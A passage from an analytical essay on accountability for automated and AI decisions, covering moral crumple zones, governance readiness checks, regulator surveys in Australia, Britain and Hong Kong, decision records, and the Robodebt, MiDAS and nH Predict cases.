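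The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, though they warn that their measures miss many defects and that the company is an unusually favourable case. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the study can't establish the exact size of AI's effect.

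If the results hold up, approving decisions without reading them needn't lead to more mistakes, but the organisation can still lose the ability to explain what it approved. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A software company can reverse a bad change in minutes once somebody notices it, but a claimant who didn't appeal may never get the money back.

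### Blame without control

When a decision goes wrong, the reviewer is the only person who signed it, though nobody involved understood it. She can say that the tests passed, and whoever ran the tests can say that the agent reported its task complete.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

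Her clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

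American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Airbus, the aircraft's maker, had already found a problem with ice in these sensors and begun to replace them, but not yet on that plane. Elish argues that the phrase "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the cockpit, the training and the sensors. She doesn't claim that the pilots made no mistakes.

Green found the same pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief had chosen to give detectives a system that was nearly always wrong and rely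 on them to catch its errors.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public nearly two years later, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks crumple zones form mostly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which an operator could apparently have stepped in. Her article covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, not legal liability, which courts often place on the organisation, as Air Canada found.

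The reviewer with 10.8 seconds per case fits Elish's description. She could have stopped any single decision, and the log will show that she didn't. Managers who add her approval step to reassure a regulator may be sincere, but the step does little to protect the claimant and gives the managers someone to discipline.

### The case that software is easier to inspect

One objection is that checking individual human decisions never worked very well either. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that although American law forbids employers to discriminate, it is very hard to prove that a particular manager did. People lie about their reasons, and often they don't know them and make up an explanation afterwards. Asking a manager what she would have decided about the same candidate with a different name won't produce a reliable answer.

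With software, an investigator can change the name on an application and run the program again, and can do this for every candidate the company ever rejected. The investigator can also look up which data the developers used and which outcome they trained the model to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading such a system's code won't show what it will do, but they argue that running it will. Even where a person has the final say, good records can show each case in which that person departed from the software's recommendation.

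In an earlier study of pre-trial decisions in New York, some of the same researchers found that an algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. In principle, the city could jail 42% fewer people without any more crime.

Software testing also gets around the limit on how many files people can read. Suppose the organisation with 2,000 cases a day wants to install a new version of its system. It reruns last year's 500,000 cases on the old and new versions overnight, and the results differ in 60 of them. One reviewer can read those 60 files properly in two and a half days. The organisation couldn't test a new employee this way, because a person can't work through half a million old cases and wouldn't decide them the same way twice.

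This argument defeats any claim that automated decisions are inherently harder to govern, but the advantage exists only if someone runs the tests. Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits depend on rules that require organisations to store all the components of an algorithm, including its training data, and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

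Whoever runs the test must also know what a right answer looks like. Comparing two versions of a system reveals only where they differ, so it will miss a misreading of the law that both share. Discrimination is unusually easy to test for, because the investigator can change one characteristic and see whether the outcome changes. But rerunning the system can't show whether an insurer treated a customer fairly by closing her claim after 30 days.

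AI agents are harder to rerun than scoring models. If the retailer's refund agent repeats a case a month later, the courier's tracking page may have changed. Even if the page is the same, the agent may take different steps. The retailer would need a stored copy of every input the agent received, and it would have to run the case many times to find out how often the agent refuses the refund.

### Owning the batch

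Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options for an organisation whose software makes decisions faster than people can review them. It can slow the software to a rate people can check, and lose most of the benefit. It can let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation, though they concede that this leaves the responsibility vacuum in place for individual decisions. Or it can make someone responsible for batches of decisions, or for the whole system.

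Under this kind of ownership, the owner at the organisation with 2,000 cases a day would decide every Monday whether the current version may run for another week, and on which kinds of case, instead of approving individual cases. She would spend half a day rerunning a fixed set of old cases, two days reading 48 files chosen for their difficulty, and half a day on complaints and successful appeals, three days in all. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, G is 1 and H is about 1.7, so she has the capacity to make the decision as well as the authority.

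Stock markets already have controls of this sort. Automated trading became too fast for anyone to supervise each trade. After failures, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when the market behaves abnormally and don't require anyone to judge whether individual trades were sensible.

This means the owner has to accept that some decisions will be wrong and that she won't know which. If the system gets 0.5% of cases wrong, 50 people a week receive a bad decision that she has, in effect, approved. Somebody has to say openly whether 50 is tolerable. That is uncomfortable to put in writing, which is probably one reason organisations prefer to pretend that a person checked each case. Those 50 people also need a way to get a person to review their case. One reviewer can hear 24 appeals a day, which is enough only if no more than 1.2% of people appeal.

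Making someone responsible for a batch of decisions doesn't replace judgement where the law requires a person to consider the individual, such as a taxpayer who lost her records in a flood. For these decisions, the organisation has to pay for human reviewers or stop automating.

Naming an owner could also become a formality, like another signature. Bodkin and colleagues propose a check against this for AI laboratories, where agents now write most of the code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains its models, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people would be accountable for all of it, however much AI had produced, and would have to explain, without consulting an AI, how it is designed, how it behaves and how it fails. Together they would have to cover every important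 aspect of the work.

An auditor could hold the same meeting with the owner of a claims system, and ask why the threshold is 80, which customers it affects most and what changed after the app's release. Sampling becomes useful again here, because owners who don't understand their systems are likely to be far more common than one in 10,000. If a quarter of owners couldn't answer, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

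If the people responsible fail, the proposed scheme would require the laboratory to stop releasing anything that depends on their work until they can explain it. Bodkin and colleagues insist that nobody should face discipline or a worse performance review for failing. Penalizing the system instead is a reasonable way to avoid creating another crumple zone, but it works only if the auditors can stop a release that a senior manager wants.

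## How far deployment runs ahead of governance readiness

An auditor can hold up a release only if somebody inside the organisation has the power to stop it. The fourth premise is that organisations assign such powers late, because they introduce and change systems faster than they revise roles and checks. Testing this requires measuring both speeds. Many people count AI deployments, but hardly anyone records when organisations introduce the checks.

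### Four checks on launch day

Governance readiness has four parts, and for the insurer's claims-triage system someone could check all of them in a day.

| What should be in place | A check on the day | What would not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | Phone the person named and ask what would make them stop the system | A committee, or someone who learns about the role from the call |
| Controls | Put through 20 old claims, including several the system ought not to close, and see whether anyone catches a wrong closure | The supplier's own test report |
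| Records | Pick a claim from that morning and rebuild the decision from stored data | A log that shows only the outcome |
| Power to stop | Switch the system off for an hour and see whether staff can handle claims without it | A switch that nobody has tried |

An AI policy sets out how an organisation intends to use AI in general. A good policy makes a new system more likely to pass these checks, but an organisation can easily have one without being ready. One Australian financial firm required staff to enter every model in a register and had built a system to maintain it. When the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, asked about its AI, the firm discovered that models were missing from the register. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) describes the case.

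British figures have the same weakness. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 84% of firms reported having a person accountable for AI and over half reported nine or more governance components, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). A firm could truthfully report both and still launch a system that fails all four checks.

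Readiness can also lapse after launch. If the supplier replaces the scoring model in week ten, the 20 claims tested on launch day are no evidence of how the new version performs. A change that can alter outcomes is in effect another launch, so someone needs to run the checks again.

### How the checks fall behind

A pilot usually gets a light approval because it is small and temporary. Suppose the insurer tries its triage system on one state's storm claims for three months. The results look good, and the claims manager moves the staff who did the work by hand to other jobs. In the fourth month she adds two more states. Nobody declares the pilot over, so nobody applies for the full approval a launch would need, although the software has been closing real customers' claims since the first day. ASIC counted any model in a pilot study as "in development". That is sensible for statistics, but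 a firm that used the same rule for approvals could classify a system as in development for years.

Suppliers also add AI, through ordinary updates, to software that a company approved long ago. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reported that suppliers increasingly embed AI in software, platforms and developer tools. It saw few contracts with specific terms on model updates or on notifying the customer of incidents. In ASIC's sample, third parties had developed the models in 30% of AI uses, and at four firms they had developed all of them. One firm could not identify the technique behind some of its models, and told ASIC that vendors were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature".

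Even a proper approval covers only the version of a system that existed at the time. ASIC compares two lenders that used models, presumably approved ones, to score credit risk. At the first, an outside vendor recalibrated the scores. The lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing", and nobody documented the effect of the change. At the second, staff noticed odd scores during weekly monitoring, traced the cause and found that no customers had been harmed. With an AI agent, the change can be as small as a new sentence in its prompt (the written instructions it works from), which a company may not treat as a software change.

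Employees can start using AI without a formal project. APRA found staff using AI tools outside approved controls, while many companies relied on policies or after-the-fact checks instead of blocking the tools. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner examined 24 organisations that used personal data in AI systems. All 24 let staff use generative AI, but only 17 had written rules for it, and five more planned to write them (PCPD, *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations*, 2026). If a claims handler pastes a medical report into a chatbot and asks whether to pay the claim, software becomes part of the decision without a launch at which anyone could have checked it.

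Committees that approve AI often meet on a fixed schedule, and ASIC found some that met infrequently and had poorly defined mandates. If a committee meets every 13 weeks, a proposal that arrives at a random time waits six and a half weeks on average, and another 13 if the committee asks for more information. A product manager whose competitor has just launched something similar has a strong incentive to describe the change as minor to avoid this delay. One firm whose governance was still unfinished told ASIC that it would be "left behind" if it did not use more AI.

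### Twenty-six changes between reviews

Suppose the supplier updates the triage system every two weeks and the insurer reviews it once a year, so the system changes 26 times between reviews. The reviewer examines the version in use that day, after the 25 earlier versions have closed claims.

If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of the year's 26 updates does so is 1 − 0.98^26, or about 41%. A fault introduced in week 2 goes unreviewed for 50 weeks until the annual review, and the average wait across all 26 updates is 25 weeks. At 40,000 claims a year, the faulty system would process about 19,000 claims during an average wait, unless somebody notices the fault earlier or a later update happens to remove it.

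Quarterly reviews would cut the average wait to about six weeks, at four times the cost. Letting changes trigger reviews would probably be better. A security patch shouldn't alter which claims the system closes, but a new scoring model almost certainly will. The insurer could rerun its old claims after each change and hold a review only if the results differ. If that happened four times a year, it would hold as many reviews as on a quarterly schedule, but each would come right after a change that altered the results.

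Someone still has to decide what counts as a material change, and that judgement can be wrong too, as it was when the ATO classed its new models as routine.

### How many organisations use AI

Estimates of AI adoption in Britain differ widely. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which found that 16% of all firms, and 21% of those in finance and real estate, had adopted AI. In the financial regulators' own survey, published in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Firm size probably explains much of the difference, since adoption among larger firms in the government survey was more than twice that among smaller ones. The 21% figure also includes real estate firms.

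In the regulators' 2026 survey, 86% of firms reported using AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the comparison with 2024 needs care, because the regulators changed both the range of questions and the mix of respondents. Even at face value, the share rose 17 points from 2022 to 2024 and 11 from 2024 to 2026, so growth did not accelerate. But once most firms use some AI, that share is a poor measure of how fast deployment is growing. The number of systems in each firm matters more, and it varies widely. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten of the 196 respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that the firms considered most important.

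Estimates of AI agent use differ even more. In the British survey, 80% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*. A Hong Kong Academy of Finance study, based on surveys and interviews between January and July, found that 13% of financial firms used agents and 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*.

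The sixfold gap between British and Hong Kong firms probably overstates the real difference in their interest in agents, because the surveys reached different kinds of firm and "agent" can mean anything from a coding assistant to a program that pays suppliers. In the British survey, only 2% of respondents gave any agent broad autonomy, which would be about two of the 105 firms that answered in full. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

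British financial firms have barely begun to deploy agents that make decisions on their own. Most of their agents recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. However, a recommendation can determine the outcome, as in *SCHUFA*, and the survey does not measure how often staff disagree with their agents.

### What regulators found inside firms

ASIC's review is the most useful starting point because it compared governance with AI use firm by firm. ASIC collected information on 624 AI uses that affected consumers at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms as of December 2023. It read the firms' policies, met 12 of the firms in June 2024, and then placed each firm in one of four groups. ASIC chose firms it thought likely to use AI, so the sample doesn't represent the industry, and it did not test what happened to customers.

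| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI use | 9 firms | 4 firms |
| Significant AI use | 2 firms | 8 firms |

In *Beware the gap*, ASIC concluded that governance lagged behind AI use at two firms, ran ahead of it at four and was broadly aligned with it at 17, a much milder result than the title suggests. Nine of the 17 were aligned because they had little AI and little governance for it. The two firms where governance lagged were relatively small, and neither used generative AI. ASIC was mainly worried about the future. Fourteen firms planned to use more AI, and 13 of them were also planning or making improvements to governance, but only one appeared to have made its improvements first.

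ASIC describes a governance lag at one firm that used an AI model to predict which applicants would default. The score fed into decisions about whether to lend and how much. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee described "incomplete model documentation" and the lack of a monitoring process. It called the model a "black box" and said nobody could explain how the variables affected an applicant's score. The firm used the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. At launch, the firm would have failed the check on records and probably the one on controls, and it still failed both ten months later.

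ASIC's count is a flawed measure of readiness, because readiness requires a decision owner for the particular system. The firms ASIC rated most mature had an AI strategy, an AI committee, board reporting and organisation-wide accountability. Firms in the middle of its scale generally had owners for individual models or business units, but not always a senior executive with overall responsibility. A lower-ranked firm could therefore have a decision owner for a particular system when a top-ranked firm did not.

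APRA's review was more critical. In late 2025 it examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds, all of which were adopting AI, and it published its findings in April 2026. Most recognised that existing rules applied to AI, but "few have operationalised governance in practice". APRA found weaknesses in how they monitored systems after launch, controlled changes and retired systems. Companies relied on checks at a single point in time, and few monitored their models continuously, although the models could drift. Internal audit teams often lacked the skills to examine AI, so their work tended to come after deployment.

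APRA did not say how many companies it reviewed or how many it meant by "few". It wrote the letter to make companies act, so it had little reason to dwell on the ones that did well. Its findings sound worse than ASIC's, but the two reviews don't show whether the gap widened between 2023 and 2025, as ASIC had feared it would. APRA examined a group of the largest companies and judged them on what they did in practice, while ASIC mostly compared documents and structures.

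In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its testing with firms that year. One firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposals before deployment. Others had added governance only after deployment, or had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The examples confirm that both kinds of lag exist in Britain, but not how common they are.

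In the 2026 British survey, only 24% of firms said they had an in-depth understanding of the AI systems they bought from third parties, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The firms were reporting to their own regulators, and few would want to look careless, so the true share with an in-depth understanding is unlikely to be higher. Only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a cloud or model supplier. A decision owner whose company can't operate without the supplier will be very reluctant to use her power to stop the system.

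The best evidence against the premise that deployment runs ahead of governance readiness comes from Hong Kong. The privacy commissioner checked 60 organisations, from banks and government departments to beauty services, and published the results in May 2026. Of these, 95% used AI, up 15 percentage points from a year earlier. Among the 24 organisations whose AI systems used personal data, 23 had tested the systems and 19 had assessed the effect on privacy before introducing them. Nineteen had a committee or a designated person overseeing AI, the same share as in 2025. The share carrying out regular audits had risen by about 17 points, to 63%. The commissioner found no breach of the privacy ordinance.

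Organisations with that record have not let deployment run far ahead of their checks. But the commissioner was checking privacy, and an insurer can wrongly refuse a claim without mishandling anyone's data. Many of the systems were chatbots, document scanners and text generators, which are easier to be ready for. Nineteen organisations also said a person kept control of the decisions, but that doesn't show how many cases the person had to review.

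### Percentages that do not hold up

Industry surveys report higher AI adoption than regulators do. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports that all but 1% of UK financial firms use AI. The figure comes from a survey by Finastra, an IT supplier to the industry, whose chief executive said institutions were no longer debating whether to adopt AI. It may be accurate for the firms that answered, but it doesn't describe the sector, where the official survey found 21% in a slightly wider group about a year earlier.

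Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey that put AI adoption at around 80%, but found a significant gap between firms in early experiments and those using AI throughout the institution. The adoption figure is nearly useless for judging whether governance has kept up, because it includes both groups and the experimenters may have no live systems to govern.

The claim that 80% of British financial firms have deployed AI agents is based on the 105 firms that answered in full. About 84 of them had deployed an agent, mostly one that offers advice to staff. Quoting the 80% without the 2% gives the impression that most British financial firms have handed decisions to software.

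ASIC's figures on generative AI give it good reason to watch the technology, but they start from too small a base to be a good basis for predicting growth. ASIC said that adoption was increasing exponentially, and firms reported one new use in 2021, two in 2022 and 18 in 2023. But the whole sample had only 22 uses in operation and 26 in development, and most of them belonged to the eight firms with mature governance.

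The reported ratio of machine identities to human ones also varies. Kurtz and Krawiecka give it as more than 80 to 1 in their abstract and as high as 144 to 1 in their glossary, though the higher figure may be an extreme case. Machine identities also include much more than AI.

Readiness figures from consultancies have the opposite problem, because companies that sell governance advice benefit when few firms look ready. The surveys on who leads AI strategy are an example. Software vendors benefit when adoption looks universal, so subtracting readiness figures from adoption figures gives a large gap that may reflect the sellers' interests more than conditions at the firms surveyed. The subtraction also mixes units, because readiness has to be judged for each system, while adoption surveys count a firm with one chatbot the same as one with 200 credit models.

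### When a lag does no harm

Some delay is normal because people learn what can go wrong with a new tool partly by using it, and rules written beforehand may cover the wrong risks. ASIC found that some firms had AI policies covering only generative AI, which made up 5% of the uses in operation. Those firms had apparently written rules for the technology in the news and left out the credit and pricing models already affecting their customers.

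Too much control also has drawbacks. At a supplier's conference in South Africa, Norbit Williams, a manager at the electricity company Eskom, said his company did not want to "over-govern" because that would stop it using AI effectively (Nkhwashu, 2026, *AI adoption exposes governance gaps as organisations race to keep up*). He also described a "massive gap" between the tools in use and the governance for them. Hong Kong's securities regulator similarly wants controls in proportion to an application's permissions and possible impact, and doesn't require a person to approve every output.

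Kurtz and Krawiecka disagree that this is an ordinary lag. They argue that AI agents change so quickly that rules for them begin to go out of date before organisations adopt them, so the gap will not close as earlier ones did. This is plausible for rules about how a particular kind of agent may use a particular tool, but much less so for the four launch-day checks. A company can replace its agent every month and keep the same decision owner, who will still need records and a way to stop the agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka themselves propose building governance around features that stay stable while the technology changes.

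A rough estimate of the harm from deploying a system before its governance checks are in place is n × t × e × c. Here n is the number of decisions the system makes each day, t is the number of days it runs without the checks, e is the share of decisions that go wrong and that the checks would have caught, and c is the loss that remains from each of those decisions after any reversal.

Suppose two hypothetical systems each run for 300 days before anyone sets up checks. One summarises 2,000 meetings a day, and 5% of its summaries contain an error that a check would have caught and that costs somebody a minute. Over the 300 days, it makes 30,000 errors, which waste 500 hours. The other decides on 100 loan applications a day and wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 300 people in total. The meeting tool makes 100 times as many errors, but most companies could safely set up its checks later, whereas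 the lender needs checks in place on the first day.

Regulators have some information on n and t, and almost none on e. ASIC did not test outcomes for consumers, and APRA's findings concern companies' arrangements, not their customers. The firm with the unexplainable credit model could have supplied the missing evidence by using the simpler model to rescore every application the old model had handled, then having someone read the cases in which the decision changed. A dozen changed decisions with no pattern would mean the lag did little damage, while 800, with most of the refusals going to self-employed applicants, would mean it was harmful.

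To measure the lag, a company would also need to record the date of each system's first live decision and the date the system first passed all four checks. A lag that shrinks from ten months to two weeks over successive launches suggests that the company is learning. If a lag reappears whenever the supplier changes the model, the company has a faulty process, even if each lag is short.

Companies should record whether their older systems meet current governance standards. One insurer told ASIC that it now considers whether to tell customers about its use of AI, but had not applied that policy to a model already affecting people's claims. "It wasn't in our process then; it is now," the insurer said. The company could truthfully report that all its new systems meet the current standard while the older model still handles claims under the standard of several years ago.

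## How outside scrutiny exposes the gap

The insurer's triage software could close claims for years before anyone asked how it did so. Suppose a customer with a leaking roof takes her closed claim to an ombudsman. An investigator asks the company who decided to close the claim, under what authority and with what information. The investigator also asks who checked the decision and who could have stopped it. If a claims handler had refused the claim, the insurer could answer most of these questions by asking the handler, but when software closed it, the insurer has only the records it stored at the time.

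### What a decision record has to hold

| Question | What would answer it | What the insurer has |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The name of the decision owner on that date | An acceptance form signed by a manager who has since changed jobs |
| Under what authority? | The policy clause that allowed closure after 30 days, as worded on that date | The current policy wording |
| On what information? | The photographs as the model received them, the model version, the score and the threshold | The score |
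| Who checked? | The reviewer's name, what they opened and what they concluded | Nothing, because nobody reviews claims above 80 |
| Who could have stopped it? | The people with that power, and any warnings they had received | A list of IT administrators |

An investigator could easily examine the wrong photographs. The customer still has sharp originals on her phone, but they would not show why the claim scored 84. The model received blurred copies from the new app, and unless the insurer kept them, the score can no longer be explained.

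The insurer may still have a privacy assessment, a test report, a signed approval and a log of every letter it sent. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), an analytical paper by an independent researcher, classes such documents as compliance evidence, which shows that an organisation followed a procedure. The paper distinguishes this from governance evidence, which lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process behind it was adequate for the risk. The organisation must capture governance evidence when it makes the decision, because nobody can reliably recreate it later.

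In one example, a fraud-detection system scores a transaction at 0.72. The bank reviews anything that scores 0.75 or more, so the transaction goes through, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. The bank can prove that it followed its procedure, but an investigator would also want to know whether 0.72 was a sensible score for that transaction, why the bank chose 0.75, and whether that threshold suited that type of payment. To answer, the bank needs the score, the threshold, the path through its rules and the reasons for the threshold. Data scientists usually manage the score while business or compliance staff set the rules, and the two groups may keep their logs in different formats and delete them at different times.

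Rerunning the model would be of limited help, since it would produce 0.72 again. Solozobov points out that many logs contain enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), he proposes a tamper-resistant record of the data available, the rules or model version, the thresholds, signs of the decision's quality, any human override, and the time.

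Even a complete record holds only what the system received. In another of Solozobov's examples, a transaction that should have scored 0.85 scores 0.62 because the customer's recent history hasn't loaded yet. Its record looks the same as that of a safe transaction. Nobody investigates a payment that went through, so the mistake goes unnoticed until the customer complains. Wrong refusals usually leave more evidence, but only if people appeal, and he gives automated welfare suspensions as a case where many can't.

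Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want organisations to record much more than what the model did. They borrow from English administrative law, in which a judge reviewing an official's decision examines how the official reached it. They treat an automated decision as the product of a process involving people and software, which runs from the system's conception through its use and consequences to any later investigation. A perfect log of the 985 unlawful welfare cancellations would have recorded an officer's finding followed by a cancellation, but not the fact an investigator needed, that the policy team expected "may" to work like "must".

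They use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because it didn't occur to anyone to write something down. They also see a risk in recording too much, because an insurer that keeps everything holds more of its customers' private information, and its investigators have more to search.

Solozobov also rated how many parts of his six-part record different kinds of system fill without extra logging. Fixed rules fill five, and rules combined with a learned model fill three. A learned model with a human reviewer fills one, and a group of AI agents that delegate tasks to one another fills none. He based the ratings on his own judgement of the designs and tested no organisation's files. He warns that they describe a starting point, and that organisations can fail however good their records are. Two of the four cases below involved fixed rules, whose decisions are the easiest to reconstruct,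 and tens or hundreds of thousands of people still received wrong decisions.

### Robodebt: a court case and a royal commission

Australia's Robodebt scheme, meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the following year. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The program divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

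Suppose a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under rules invented for this example, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. The program spreads the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights and treats her as earning $500 in each. It then calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $2,600 in total.

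Officers had traditionally investigated a mismatch, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency now called Services Australia told people to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't reply or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the program could base the debt on the average. According to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a page on the website of an independent member of parliament, the scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money.

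Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in December 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that an average could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in other cases that year. The government neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so people who later received debt notices had no way of finding them. An outside law firm reached a similar view in draft advice in 2018, but the advice was never finalised.

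Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the agency wiped her debt, which left little for a court to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, sued after the agency took about $1,700 from her tax refund. On 27 November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared by consent that her debt was unlawful. Although the government could reproduce the calculation exactly, her entitlement depended on what she had earned in each particular fortnight, and it couldn't produce evidence of that.

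The court case established that the debt was unlawful, but not who had known. Establishing that took a royal commission, which the next government set up in August 2022 with powers to compel witnesses and documents. The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates* reports that its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither legal nor fair. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman. He had investigated Robodebt in 2017, more than two years before the government backed down, but did not settle whether it was lawful because he depended on the agencies for his information.

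Robodebt is a weaker example of a missing decision owner than the insurer. Senior officials had authority over the scheme, and several people in or around the departments had seen advice against it. Naming one more accountable person might have changed nothing. The scheme looks more like a failure to act on warnings, though a named owner who had to certify each year that the debts were lawful would have found it harder to leave legal advice in draft.

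### MiDAS: a state review and years of litigation

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly across weeks, much as Robodebt did. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many claimants had found work by then and no longer checked their accounts. If no reply arrived within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud.

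The claimant then had to repay the money, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds. Fraud requires intent. A program can detect that two figures differ, but someone's failure to answer a question they haven't seen is very poor evidence that they meant to deceive.

Claimants struggled to find out what they had supposedly done. The questionnaire asked whether they had deliberately given false information but did not give the facts behind the suspicion. Some people with lawyers won individual appeals. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and that August the agency stopped letting the program make fraud findings alone. By December 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 of the program's findings and found 93% of them wrong. In an early 2017 settlement, it agreed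 to review the rest.

| How the agency made the finding | Number of findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these figures from the 2017 review come to about 44,000 wrong findings of fraud. The error rate was much lower when a person took part, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference doesn't measure how much the staff helped. A bank would soon start supervising an employee who wrongly accused 44 out of every 100 customers of fraud.

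Claimants forced the agency to review its own findings by going to court. The review needed people who could read old files, compare them with the legal definition of fraud and record the result. Nothing technical had prevented the agency from doing this with a few hundred files in November 2013. With an error rate of 85%, the first three would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

A separate class action took much longer. Claimants filed it in 2015, and the state disputed for years whether they had sued in time and could claim damages. Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the damages claim in July 2022, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million, about nine years after the program's launch.

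### nH Predict: a company disputes that its software decided

UnitedHealth Group, an American insurer, sells private Medicare plans to older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with the records of about six million others.

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the company in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fell and broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The company stopped paying for his nursing home after less than three weeks of physical therapy, and his family paid more than $10,000 a month for about a year.

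UnitedHealth denies this. It says that nH Predict is a guide that helps care providers and families understand what care a patient may need, and that doctors make the coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The dispute over SCHUFA's credit scores was also about whether a score or the people using it made the decision, but here the insurer provides both the score and the doctors.

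In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the breach of contract claims go ahead, partly because the plan documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The contract claims therefore depend partly on who made those decisions. By 2026 the court had ordered the company to hand over internal documents about the tool. Neither the ruling nor the order settles whether the software made the decisions.

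The useful documents would show the date on which nH Predict expected each patient to go home and the date on which coverage ended. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth's defence would look weak if the two dates nearly always matched, even for patients whose own doctors objected, and strong if the company's doctors often allowed more time and wrote down why. The company could have compared these dates itself at any point since it bought naviHealth in 2020.

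The lawsuit's most repeated figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is the share of appeals that patients won. The lawsuit also claims that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case and a relative with time to help, so 90% is likely far too high for all denials. But the 18 successful appeals would still show that some denials were wrong, and the company can't use the lack of other appeals as proof that the rest were right.

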